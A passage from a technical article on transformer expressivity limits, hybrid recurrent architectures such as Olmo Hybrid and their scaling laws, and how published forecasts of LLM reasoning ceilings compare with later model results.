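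| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The puzzles are few and informal, and a model might find a shortcut past some of the steps. Subramani also mentions early signs that Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes, while earlier models managed only those that take two or three minutes. Subramani first suspected that Astra had seen the mathematics problems in training, but that can't explain its success on puzzles that were new.

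Astra is a looped transformer, but Subramani notes that its serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so depth alone seems unlikely to account for such a large improvement. Looping might explain it by letting the model look up facts more than once. If an ordinary transformer works out in layer 50 which river it needs, it can't use a fact about that river stored in layer 20, whereas a looped transformer passes through layer 20 again. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra's greater intelligence. If the number of loops is fixed, Astra is still in TC0, like an ordinary transformer, so its complexity class can't explain the improvement.

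## Whether more expressive architectures scale better

If the TC0 bound limits how well transformers learn from ordinary text, an architecture not subject to it should learn more from the same training. Merrill, Li and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, tested this in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). They replaced most of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers, proved that the resulting model can solve problems that transformers probably can't, and measured how both kinds of model scale.

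### How a recurrent layer follows the cups

A recurrent layer reads the text from left to right and carries a memory of fixed size. Older recurrent networks can follow any process with a fixed number of states, but the hardware has to process their tokens one after another. A linear recurrent layer restricts the update to

Hₜ = AₜHₜ₋₁ + Bₜ

where H is the memory, and Aₜ and Bₜ depend only on the layer's input at token t. The hardware can merge such updates in pairs, so training stays parallel. The order of the updates still matters, because multiplying by one matrix and then another differs from doing it the other way round. Attention has no comparable operation, since it only averages over positions.

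Parity shows what the memory must be able to do. The memory can be a single number h that starts at 0. When the layer reads a 0, h stays the same. When it reads a 1, the layer multiplies h by −1 and adds 1. For the input 1011, h becomes 1, 1, 0 and then 1, and the final 1 means that the number of 1s is odd.

This works because of the factor −1. Most linear recurrent designs allowed only factors between 0 and 1. With those factors, a long row of 1s pushes the memory steadily in one direction until, at finite precision, it stops changing, while the correct answer keeps alternating. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved that the same problem arises when the memory is multiplied by a matrix. The relevant factors are then the matrix's eigenvalues, the amounts by which it scales certain directions. At finite precision,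 a linear recurrent model can compute parity at every length only if some update matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real.

DeltaNet, one such design, multiplies its memory by I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1 and β lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the memory holds the numbers 3 and 7, and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the update replaces both numbers with their average, 5, which erases their order. Grazzi and colleagues doubled the range of β, to between 0 and 2. With β = 2, the same update swaps the 3 and the 7.

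A layer that can swap any two entries can follow five cups through any number of swaps, and that version of the cup problem is also complete for NC1. Other linear designs, including the popular Mamba, lack this ability. Mamba rescales each part of its memory separately, and Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that it stays in TC0.

### What the memory loses, and what a mixture gains

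Recurrent layers are weak at recall. Suppose a prompt lists m bits, followed by a question about the bit at one position. The question comes last and could be about any bit, so the layer's memory has to hold all of them. A memory of fixed size can't do that once m is large enough, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. An attention layer can instead look up the bit at the requested position.

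To show what attention and recurrent layers can do together in a hybrid model, Merrill and colleagues define a task called state-based recall. The prompt gives a list of bits, five variables that each point to a position in the list, and a series of swaps between the variables. The model must report the bit that the first variable points to after the swaps. A transformer cannot follow the swaps (if TC0 ≠ NC1), and a recurrent network cannot store the bits.

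A hybrid can solve the task with its layers in either order. Recurrent layers can work out where the first variable ends up pointing, and attention can then look up the bit. Or attention can fetch all five bits first, and recurrent layers can then shuffle the bits instead of the pointers.

This result is not very surprising, because the task was built to need both abilities. A second theorem is more general. Hybrids with polynomially many padding tokens can solve every problem in NC1, whereas padded transformers stay in TC0. The proof uses Barrington's translation. Attention layers write the list of rearrangements into the padding positions, and recurrent layers carry them out. A padded hybrid can therefore evaluate any Boolean formula. A recurrent network cannot do so alone, even with padding, because evaluating a formula that puts each operator before its parts can require memory proportional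 to the formula's length.

Hybrids also have an upper bound on what they can compute, only slightly above NC1. They therefore probably still can't reason with arbitrary if–then rules in one pass, because that problem is P-complete.

### Small models trained on short programs

Merrill and colleagues trained four-layer models on three tasks written as short Python programs. The tasks were tracking five variables through a series of updates, recall from a list of bits, and state-based recall. Training problems had up to 64 updates in the two tasks that use them. The table gives accuracy with 128 updates or bits, for the best of several training runs. Guessing gives about 20% accuracy on tracking and 50% on the other two tasks.

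| Model | Tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23% | 96% | 54% |
| Recurrent, with negative eigenvalues | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Recurrent, without them | 22% | 67% | 57% |
| Hybrid, with negative eigenvalues | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid, without them | 36% | 100% | 57% |

The results match the theory's predictions, but the theory doesn't explain all of them. The transformer scored only 51% after four updates and 28% after eight. Since the four-layer transformers in *Ceiling of a Task* handled about 30 rearrangements, the failure must come from training, where the programs revealed the variables only occasionally, not at every position.

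*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports the same contrast in models with 280 million parameters. After training on 15,000 program traces, a DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues tracked five objects perfectly and handled longer sequences in all five runs. The transformer did not learn the task, and the paper concludes that transformers need much denser feedback about the state. Recurrent layers thus seem to make state tracking easier to learn, and also make it possible on longer sequences.

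### Fitting scaling laws to three architectures

To find out whether any of this matters for ordinary text, Merrill and colleagues compared three architectures:

- a transformer based on Olmo 3, Ai2's earlier open model
- a purely recurrent model built from Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet whose memory also fades over time
- a hybrid with one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers

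They trained each architecture at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and optimizer settings. At each size they measured the loss after roughly 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, which gave 35 measurements of each architecture. They then fitted the usual formula, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

With all five constants free to vary, the estimates were too uncertain to compare individually. The exponents did not differ detectably, so the researchers fixed both at 0.22 for every architecture and refitted the other three constants. The brackets show 95% intervals.

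| Constant | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| B (data) | 94.9 (88.7 to 102.0) | 83.7 (80.2 to 87.1) |
| A (parameters) | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| E (floor) | 1.569 (1.54 to 1.60) | 1.597 (1.58 to 1.61) |

Only the intervals for B do not overlap. Because loss falls slowly as data grows, a 12% reduction in B would let the hybrid reach the same loss with about 1.8 times fewer tokens if everything else were equal ((94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8).

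Merrill and colleagues base their projections on the fit with free exponents. They estimate that, to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in the study, a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many at 7 billion and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The interval for the 70 billion estimate runs from 0.71 to 5.81, and a value below 1 would mean that the hybrid needs more tokens. Of the six model sizes projected, only 3 billion has an interval that excludes values below 1.

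The hybrid's advantage is clearer at the scales where the researchers have data. At 10¹⁹ training operations, the fitted loss is 3.04 for the hybrid and 3.12 for the transformer, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. At 10²² operations, the interval includes zero.

When the exponents are fixed, the hybrid has a lower B but a slightly higher floor. At 7 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, these two effects nearly cancel, so the fixed-exponent formulas predict almost the same loss for both architectures. But the free fit predicts an advantage for the hybrid at that size, and the trained models showed one.

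### The comparison at 7 billion parameters

Ai2 trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3 7B's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MMLU exam questions with 49% fewer. On six other benchmarks, it needed 19% to 58% fewer tokens to match Olmo 3 7B.

The benefits were uneven. After the main training phase, the hybrid scored 27.0% on mathematics against 23.3% for Olmo 3, but 17.1% on code against 19.6%. After a second phase on selected data, it led in all five subject areas. Merrill and colleagues then applied Olmo 3's recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. The resulting hybrid scored higher on MMLU (73.6% against 69.1%) but much lower on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition (10.1% against 23.5%). The researchers suspect that the training data for this stage suits the older model better.

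This comparison is less controlled than the scaling study. Olmo Hybrid used an improved data mix and a different learning rate schedule, and it has 3% more parameters. Each model also had only one full training run. Some of the 35% may therefore not come from the recurrent layers, although early trial runs with the old data mix showed similar trends.

### Discrete tasks and the share that is inexpressible

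MMLU contains no long shuffles, but Merrill and colleagues explain why the ability to follow them might still help, using a model of scaling that Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. It treats language modelling as a huge number of separate tasks, each of which a language model has either learned or not. The k-th most common task accounts for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and a language model learns it after seeing T tokens that use it. Learning a task lowers the loss in one step, but there are so many small steps that the total looks like a smooth power law.

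The new assumption is that an architecture cannot express some share ε of the tasks, regardless of how common they are. A model can still approximate an inexpressible task by memorizing common cases. That may take more tokens (T′ instead of T) and more parameters (C′ instead of C), and may lower the loss by less (Δ′ instead of Δ). If L₀ is the loss on a task before the model learns it, the constants of the scaling law become

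- E = L₀ − (1 − ε)Δ − εΔ′
- A ∝ (L₀ − E) × (C + ε(C′ − C))^α
- B ∝ (1 − ε)ΔT^β + εΔ′T′^β, where β = α/(1 + α)

Because the share ε does not appear in the exponents, a more expressive architecture lowers the curve without making it steeper, which agrees with the measurements.

As an invented example, let α be 0.25, which makes β 0.2, close to the fitted values. Suppose a model needs 1,000 relevant tokens to learn an expressible task and 32,000 to learn an inexpressible one. If one training token in a million is relevant to the task, the model learns the expressible task after 1 billion tokens and the inexpressible one after 32 billion.

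Since 32^0.2 = 2, an inexpressible task counts double in B. If both kinds of task also lower the loss equally once learned, B is proportional to (1 − ε) + 2ε, or 1 + ε, where ε is the share of tasks that are inexpressible. If that share is a quarter for a transformer and a tenth for a hybrid, the ratio of their B values is 1.25/1.10 = 1.14, compared with a measured ratio of 1.13. The transformer would then need 1.14⁵, or about 1.9, times as many tokens as the hybrid.

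The match is less impressive than it looks because many other numbers would also fit. For example, they would fit if 4.5% of tasks were inexpressible for the transformer and none for the hybrid, and inexpressible tasks took about a thousand times as many tokens. Nobody has measured ε or T′.

In another version of the model, the loss on inexpressible tasks never falls as low as the loss on expressible ones. Suppose the loss is 2 on expressible tasks once learned and 3 on inexpressible ones. With the same shares as before, the floor would be 2.25 for the transformer and 2.10 for the hybrid, and no amount of data could close that gap. The measurements show no such gap. The hybrid's floor is slightly lower than the transformer's in the free fit and slightly higher in the fixed-exponent fit, and the intervals overlap in both.

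Merrill and colleagues conclude that their data best fit the version in which inexpressible tasks require more tokens but no more parameters, and do not raise the loss floor. This fits poorly with the idea that models memorize what they cannot express, since a bigger table of memorized cases should take up more parameters.

If they are right, the TC0 bound means that transformers need more training data to reach a given average loss, but it sets no visible limit on how low that loss can go. Performance on particular tasks could still hit a ceiling without it showing in the average, because tasks as rare as the cup problem barely affect it.

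### Whether expressivity is the cause

In a test that bears directly on their explanation, Merrill and colleagues also trained hybrids without negative eigenvalues and hybrids with Mamba layers, and measured how well all of them predicted text about mathematics, code and general questions. Lower scores are better.

| Model | 760M parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
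| Hybrid, Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid, Gated DeltaNet without them | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Hybrid, Mamba | 0.732 | 0.698 |

Removing negative eigenvalues ruined long state tracking in the small models, but here it made no difference. This is strong evidence that hybrids don't predict text better because they can follow long shuffles. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, but point out that Gated DeltaNet might still solve some other NC1-complete problems without negative eigenvalues, which is an open question.

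The researchers see support for the theory in the weaker results of Mamba hybrids, which cannot solve problems outside TC0. But those hybrids beat the transformer at all six sizes below 1 billion parameters, so at least part of the benefit must come from something other than expressivity. More stable training may be one source. During the 7-billion-parameter runs, sudden jumps in the size of the training updates became increasingly common for Olmo 3 but stayed rare for the hybrid.

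A model may also never learn to use an ability its architecture allows. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) found that pretrained models track state poorly without special training, and that their scores depend heavily on the problem's format.

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared the probabilities that Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid assigned to each actual next token in the same texts, to find where the hybrid's advantage comes from. The hybrid's probability was about 4% higher on average for nouns, verbs and other content words, and 2% higher for words such as "the" and "of". The advantage nearly vanished when a token completed a phrase that had already appeared in the text, where attention can copy the answer. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) adds a purely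 recurrent model with 1 billion parameters, which beat the transformer on non-repeated content words but fell behind on repeated text.

This pattern suggests that recurrent layers help a model keep track of what a text is about, but it does not show that the model computes anything beyond TC0. Li and Merrill also found that the hybrid did better on artificial texts that introduce two people with different roles and later require the right pronoun for one of them. Nothing about the people changes later in the text, so a transformer could in principle find the pronoun by looking up the earlier sentence.

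### Another scaling study, and the hybrids in use

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to a transformer and six kinds of hybrid, one of which used Gated DeltaNet. The models had 15 to 104 million parameters. The loss curves of all seven architectures nearly coincided, so the study did not find the same advantage.

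Qiao and colleagues' hybrids had equal numbers of attention and recurrent layers and no negative eigenvalues, but neither difference is likely to explain the conflicting results. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, hybrids with equal numbers of both layers beat the transformer at six of seven sizes, and negative eigenvalues did not matter. The two studies also used different data and performance measures, and Qiao and colleagues trained for much longer relative to model size, with 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. It remains unclear which of these differences accounts for the conflict.

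Qiao and colleagues also tested what each kind of layer contributes on long documents. When they limited the recurrent layers of trained models to roughly the last 2,000 tokens, predictions hardly changed. Applying the same limit to the attention layers made predictions much worse. In these models, at least, the recurrent memory carried little information over long distances.

Hybrids have nonetheless become common among open-weight models. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Qwen and Kimi use Gated DeltaNet, while Granite and Nemotron use Mamba layers. A major attraction is that hybrids need less memory. With 32,000 tokens of context, a full attention layer in the Olmo 3 configuration stores 512 megabytes, while a recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about one megabyte at any context length. Efficiency is also the motive for converting existing transformers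 into hybrids in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (November 2026).

Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear all omit negative eigenvalues. Mamba hybrids are limited to TC0, and it is unknown whether Gated DeltaNet can solve problems outside TC0 without negative eigenvalues. The spread of hybrids therefore doesn't show that the models in use can solve problems outside TC0.

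## Predicted ceilings and what later models did

Between 2023 and 2025, four widely read papers argued that the transformer's design, or the mathematics of computation, limits what language models can do. Each bases a general claim about these systems on a proof or a series of failed tests. Newer models make it possible to check these claims.

### Long multiplication and logic puzzles

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks that combine many small steps: multiplying whole numbers, solving logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and owns which pet, and choosing numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum without choosing two that are next to each other in the list. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero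 as the problems grew.

More training did not help GPT-3 multiply larger numbers. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it was almost perfect at the sizes in its training data and failed at others. Adding worked solutions to the data did not change this, and neither did continuing to train long after accuracy had stopped improving, which cost $90,000. The partial calculations behind a correct answer had appeared in the training data much more often than those behind a wrong one. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match patterns from their training data instead of learning a procedure.

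They also gave a mathematical argument about errors. If each of n independent steps goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that every step is right is (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 1%, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. When each step builds on the last, a wrong intermediate result may also turn back into a right one, with some probability c. In a long chain, the success rate then cannot stay above

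c / (c + ε)

Dziri and colleagues assume that c, the chance that a wrong intermediate result still leads to the right answer, is tiny. They conclude that transformers will fail rapidly as problems grow.

But a model that checks its work and corrects mistakes has a much larger c. If ε is 1% and c is 20%, the formula rules out only success rates above 95%. The error rate ε also falls as models improve. The argument therefore applies to any long, unchecked calculation and doesn't depend on the transformer's design. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle express all three tasks.

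According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplication problems without writing any steps, but five-digit problems are still too hard for leading models that answer directly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, probably by writing out their work, and failed at 15 digits.

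These scores roughly fit the error formula. Multiplying two k-digit numbers by hand takes k² single-digit products. If only those steps count, 59% accuracy at three digits implies an error rate of about 6% per step, and 50% at eight digits implies about 1%. At the lower rate, accuracy at 15 digits would be about 9%.

The decline that Dziri and colleagues observed persists, but it starts at larger sizes. Harder steps still cause more errors. *Close enough?* (2026) found that the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, falls as multiplication problems require more carrying. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the number-picking task with the algorithm spelled out in the prompt. Accuracy still fell as the list got longer, following the curve that the paper's model of small, accumulating errors predicts.

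*Faith and Fate* is best defended as a claim about transformers used on their own. Dziri and colleagues recommended adding planning modules and methods that let a model refine its answers, and later systems improved partly by doing so. Tools help more, since a model that can run a program can multiply numbers of any practical length. Even a simple memory tool may help. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained small models to multiply numbers of up to ten digits using written steps and such a tool. It reports that tool use lets state space models, a family that includes Mamba, handle longer problems than those in training.

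### Combining two facts

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for a root cause of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. They focused on questions that combine two facts. Suppose that a prompt names the mother of each of n people, then lists the mothers' professions, and finally asks what John's mother does. Peng and colleagues prove that a single attention layer cannot answer such questions reliably if

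H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of attention heads, d the quantity of numbers each head outputs, and p the bits per number.

The proof involves three people. Xavier has the question, Grace knows who everyone's mother is, and Faye knows everyone's profession. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen, but Faye doesn't know that Helen's profession is the one he needs, so she has to send the whole list. If there are n possible professions, this takes n log₂ n bits. In an attention layer with H heads of dimension d and p bits per number, Faye's part of the prompt contributes only a weighted sum and a total weight for each head, or H(d + 1)p bits.

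For a layer with 64 heads, each with 128 numbers of 16 bits, the limit takes effect at about 10,000 people. With 20,000 people, the layer gets at least about 18% of random questions wrong. Adding a second layer removes this limit, because the first layer can find Helen and the second can look up her profession.

Peng and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem breaks down for models with several layers, but they suspected that deeper models share the weakness. As evidence, they showed wrong answers that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard gave in or before January 2024 to questions such as whether someone has a grandchild. The theorem can't explain these errors, because the prompts mention three or four people rather than 10,000, and the models had many layers and were free to reason step by step.

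A separate argument covers transformers with any fixed number of layers. One pass needs only logarithmic memory, so if L ≠ P, it can't evaluate every circuit that a prompt might describe. Peng and colleagues believe that this explains much of what *Faith and Fate* found, because multiplication and the number-picking task can be written as circuits. But both are very special circuits, and the bound doesn't rule out multiplication, which is in TC0.

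The number-picking task is also far easier than evaluating an arbitrary circuit. A solver going through the list only has to track the difference between the best total that includes the latest number and the best total that leaves it out. Dziri and colleagues used numbers from −5 to 5, so this difference is always between −10 and 5. A machine with 16 states can therefore record the differences in one sweep and choose the numbers in a second sweep backwards. This makes the task a form of state tracking, and a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for that.

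Many models still struggle to combine facts without writing out intermediate steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters on a prompt of seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. The transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Linear recurrent models did no better than guessing, so the weakness is not specific to attention.

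Training seems to be much of the problem. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts studies in which a model retrieves the linking fact but its later layers often fail to use it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on two-fact questions and tested them on questions whose links had not appeared in any two-fact training example. A standard transformer answered almost none. Two new looped designs answered nearly all when trained to predict only the answer, but when they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined.

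Larger models do much better. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can combine chains of four or five facts. The task is easier still when models write down the linking fact, a remedy Peng and colleagues suggested. They also called their complexity results "mere warnings", since the results rely on unproved conjectures and start to apply only at some unknown size. These caveats are a good defence of the theorems, but they make the theorems weak support for the paper's claim that language models cannot combine facts reliably.

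### From the cost of one pass to agents

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that a transformer can't carry out a task that needs more than N²d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of each token's vector. Attention takes about that many operations whatever the prompt asks. On their system, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asks for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation. They argue that the same limit applies to any agent that uses the model, and that a second agent can't check the first one's work because checking may take as long as the task itself.

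Journalists presented this as a permanent limit. Landymore's headline, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, turned an argument about sufficiently complex tasks into one about useful work in general.

The starting point is correct for a single pass. But a model that writes 10,000 tokens runs 10,000 passes, and its total number of operations grows accordingly. Sikka and Sikka's own examples show the problem:

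- **Listing strings.** There are 2^k strings of k symbols if each symbol is one of two. For k = 10, the full list has 1,024 strings and 10,240 symbols. A model writes such a list token by token, so the work it does grows with the length of the answer. Sikka and Sikka also say that a model can't work out how many strings there are, but that takes no list at all, because the answer is 2^k.
- **Multiplying matrices.** The textbook method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. But the matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt has at least that many tokens, and N² is at least 4n⁴. By Sikka and Sikka's own measure, even one pass has enough operations.
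- **Checking the shortest tour of 20 cities.** Comparing all possible routes would mean looking at about 10¹⁷ of them. A well-known method from 1962, which stores the best partial routes, takes about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 420 million. An agent could run it as a program.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because each step is still restricted to the same amount of computation. This is true, but a long computation can be split into simple steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem on chains of thought shows that t written tokens can simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, had already listed finite computational depth among the supposed limits that chain of thought had partly overcome.

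Sikka and Sikka's other, better reason is that reasoning tokens are limited and many tasks need far more steps than any budget allows. This will remain true for tasks that take exponential time, but ordinary programs have the same limit. Sikka and Sikka also accept that several models working together can do more than one model can, and they mention systems that combine models with other software. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any Turing machine there is an agent, with separate modules for decisions, execution and memory, that does the same computation. A single transformer with fixed precision can't do this for inputs of every length.

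### The Tower of Hanoi and the unsolvable crossings

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to list every move needed to solve a puzzle, and a single illegal move counted as failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

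The table shows where accuracy fell to about zero or, for Hanoi, began to collapse. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives the same solution lengths and explains why River Crossing has no simple formula.

| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Size at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, N disks | 2^N − 1 | 7 or 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping, N checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour |
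| River Crossing, N pairs | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, N blocks | roughly N | 30 blocks (DeepSeek-R1) |

As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

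*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, appeared within days. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the original tests included such cases and counted them as failures. The Hanoi tests also required more output than the models could produce. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy, though in only a few trials.

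Shojaee and colleagues then removed the unsolvable crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion because the collapse starts much earlier. A Hanoi puzzle with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before reaching the output limit and suggests that they cut their answers short, but that can't explain illegal moves near the beginning.

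Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four people. A boat that size makes the puzzle easy, because one pair can stay in it and ferry the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues reasonably say that the larger boat changes the puzzle. But Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the case in which the original models had collapsed. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three.

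Gemini still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the puzzle. But even when the answer is split up, all 255 moves must be right, so small errors could still add up.

*A model of errors in transformers* gives that explanation. The paper used ten disks with scrambled labels, to keep models from relying on memorized solutions, and varied the number of moves requested from the first few to many more. Accuracy again collapsed for long sequences, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. DeepSeek-R1's results in *The Illusion of Thinking* look similar. It solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per move. At that rate, it would solve nine disks about 3% of the time and ten disks about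 0.1%. A constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Shojaee and colleagues object that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they made it always choose its most likely token. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can also make mistakes when it chooses tokens deterministically. Their stronger evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same move in both cases.

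If errors are the main cause of failure, checking each step should help, and it does. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by having separate model calls vote on each move. A single unchecked run would need an error rate below one in a million moves to have even a 50% chance of success.

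Shojaee and colleagues' best defence is that they wanted to know whether a model can carry out a long procedure itself. They compare this to a mathematics exam that bans software because the teacher wants to see what the student understands. They found that including the algorithm in the prompt made no difference, which is still useful evidence of how well the models of early 2025 could carry out such procedures. This finding does not show what a system that can check its work or write a program will be able to do.

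### Full marks and a computer-checked proof

In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, according to an AFP report in ABC Color, *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Google DeepMind and OpenAI had scored 35 out of 42 points the year before, according to Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

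Two famous open problems were solved in the following months. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI expressed the results fully in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

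None of this contradicts the theorems about a single pass. Even at one token per line, writing out the Riemann proof would take 17 million passes, and the search for it took more. These systems also used other software. Huawei's Olympiad system could trace back and check its intermediate results and call tools for symbolic computation and drawing geometric figures, according to a Chinese trade report (钟, 2026, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*). Lean runs on ordinary computers, to which the transformer bounds do not apply.

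Complexity classes also don't measure the difficulty of a single problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, or of a finite set, such as the six Olympiad problems. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can find a short proof of every statement that has one, but any particular proof could still be easy or hard to find.

The achievements count against the forecasts. Sikka and Sikka argued that agents can't verify complex work because checking is often harder than doing. In formal mathematics, checking a proof is much easier than finding one, since Lean only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. A system can therefore make many mistakes in its search and still produce a correct proof. Dziri and colleagues' formula doesn't apply here because it describes unchecked errors.

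### Where the forecasts went wrong

The table sorts the four forecasts by their main error. In each case, something narrower than the forecast has held up.

| Main error | Forecast | What has held |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a one-pass bound to a system that takes many steps | Agents can't do tasks that need more than N²d operations (Sikka and Sikka) | One pass can't exceed its own number of operations, and some tasks outgrow any token budget |
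| Taking the worst case for the typical case | Models fail at multi-step tasks because evaluating arbitrary circuits is hard (Peng and colleagues) | One layer can't combine facts from very long lists |
| Reading a learning failure as an architectural one | Transformers are inherently limited at multi-step problems (Dziri and colleagues) | Accuracy falls with problem size when nothing corrects errors |
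| Treating a flaw in the test as a limit of the model | Models collapse on large River Crossing and Hanoi puzzles (Shojaee and colleagues) | The models of early 2025 made mistakes in long procedures even when they had the algorithm |

Some forecasts belong in more than one row. Peng and colleagues also used a theorem about a single layer to explain mistakes by multi-layer models that reasoned step by step. Sikka and Sikka assumed that a task requires as much computation as the slowest method for solving it. The unsolvable river-crossing puzzles explain only part of what Shojaee and colleagues found, and their Tower of Hanoi results mostly reflect accumulated errors.

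The difference between worst and typical cases also matters for hallucinations, which both Peng and colleagues and Sikka and Sikka wanted to explain. A proof that every model must be wrong on some inputs doesn't show how often those inputs occur, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) draws this distinction in its title.

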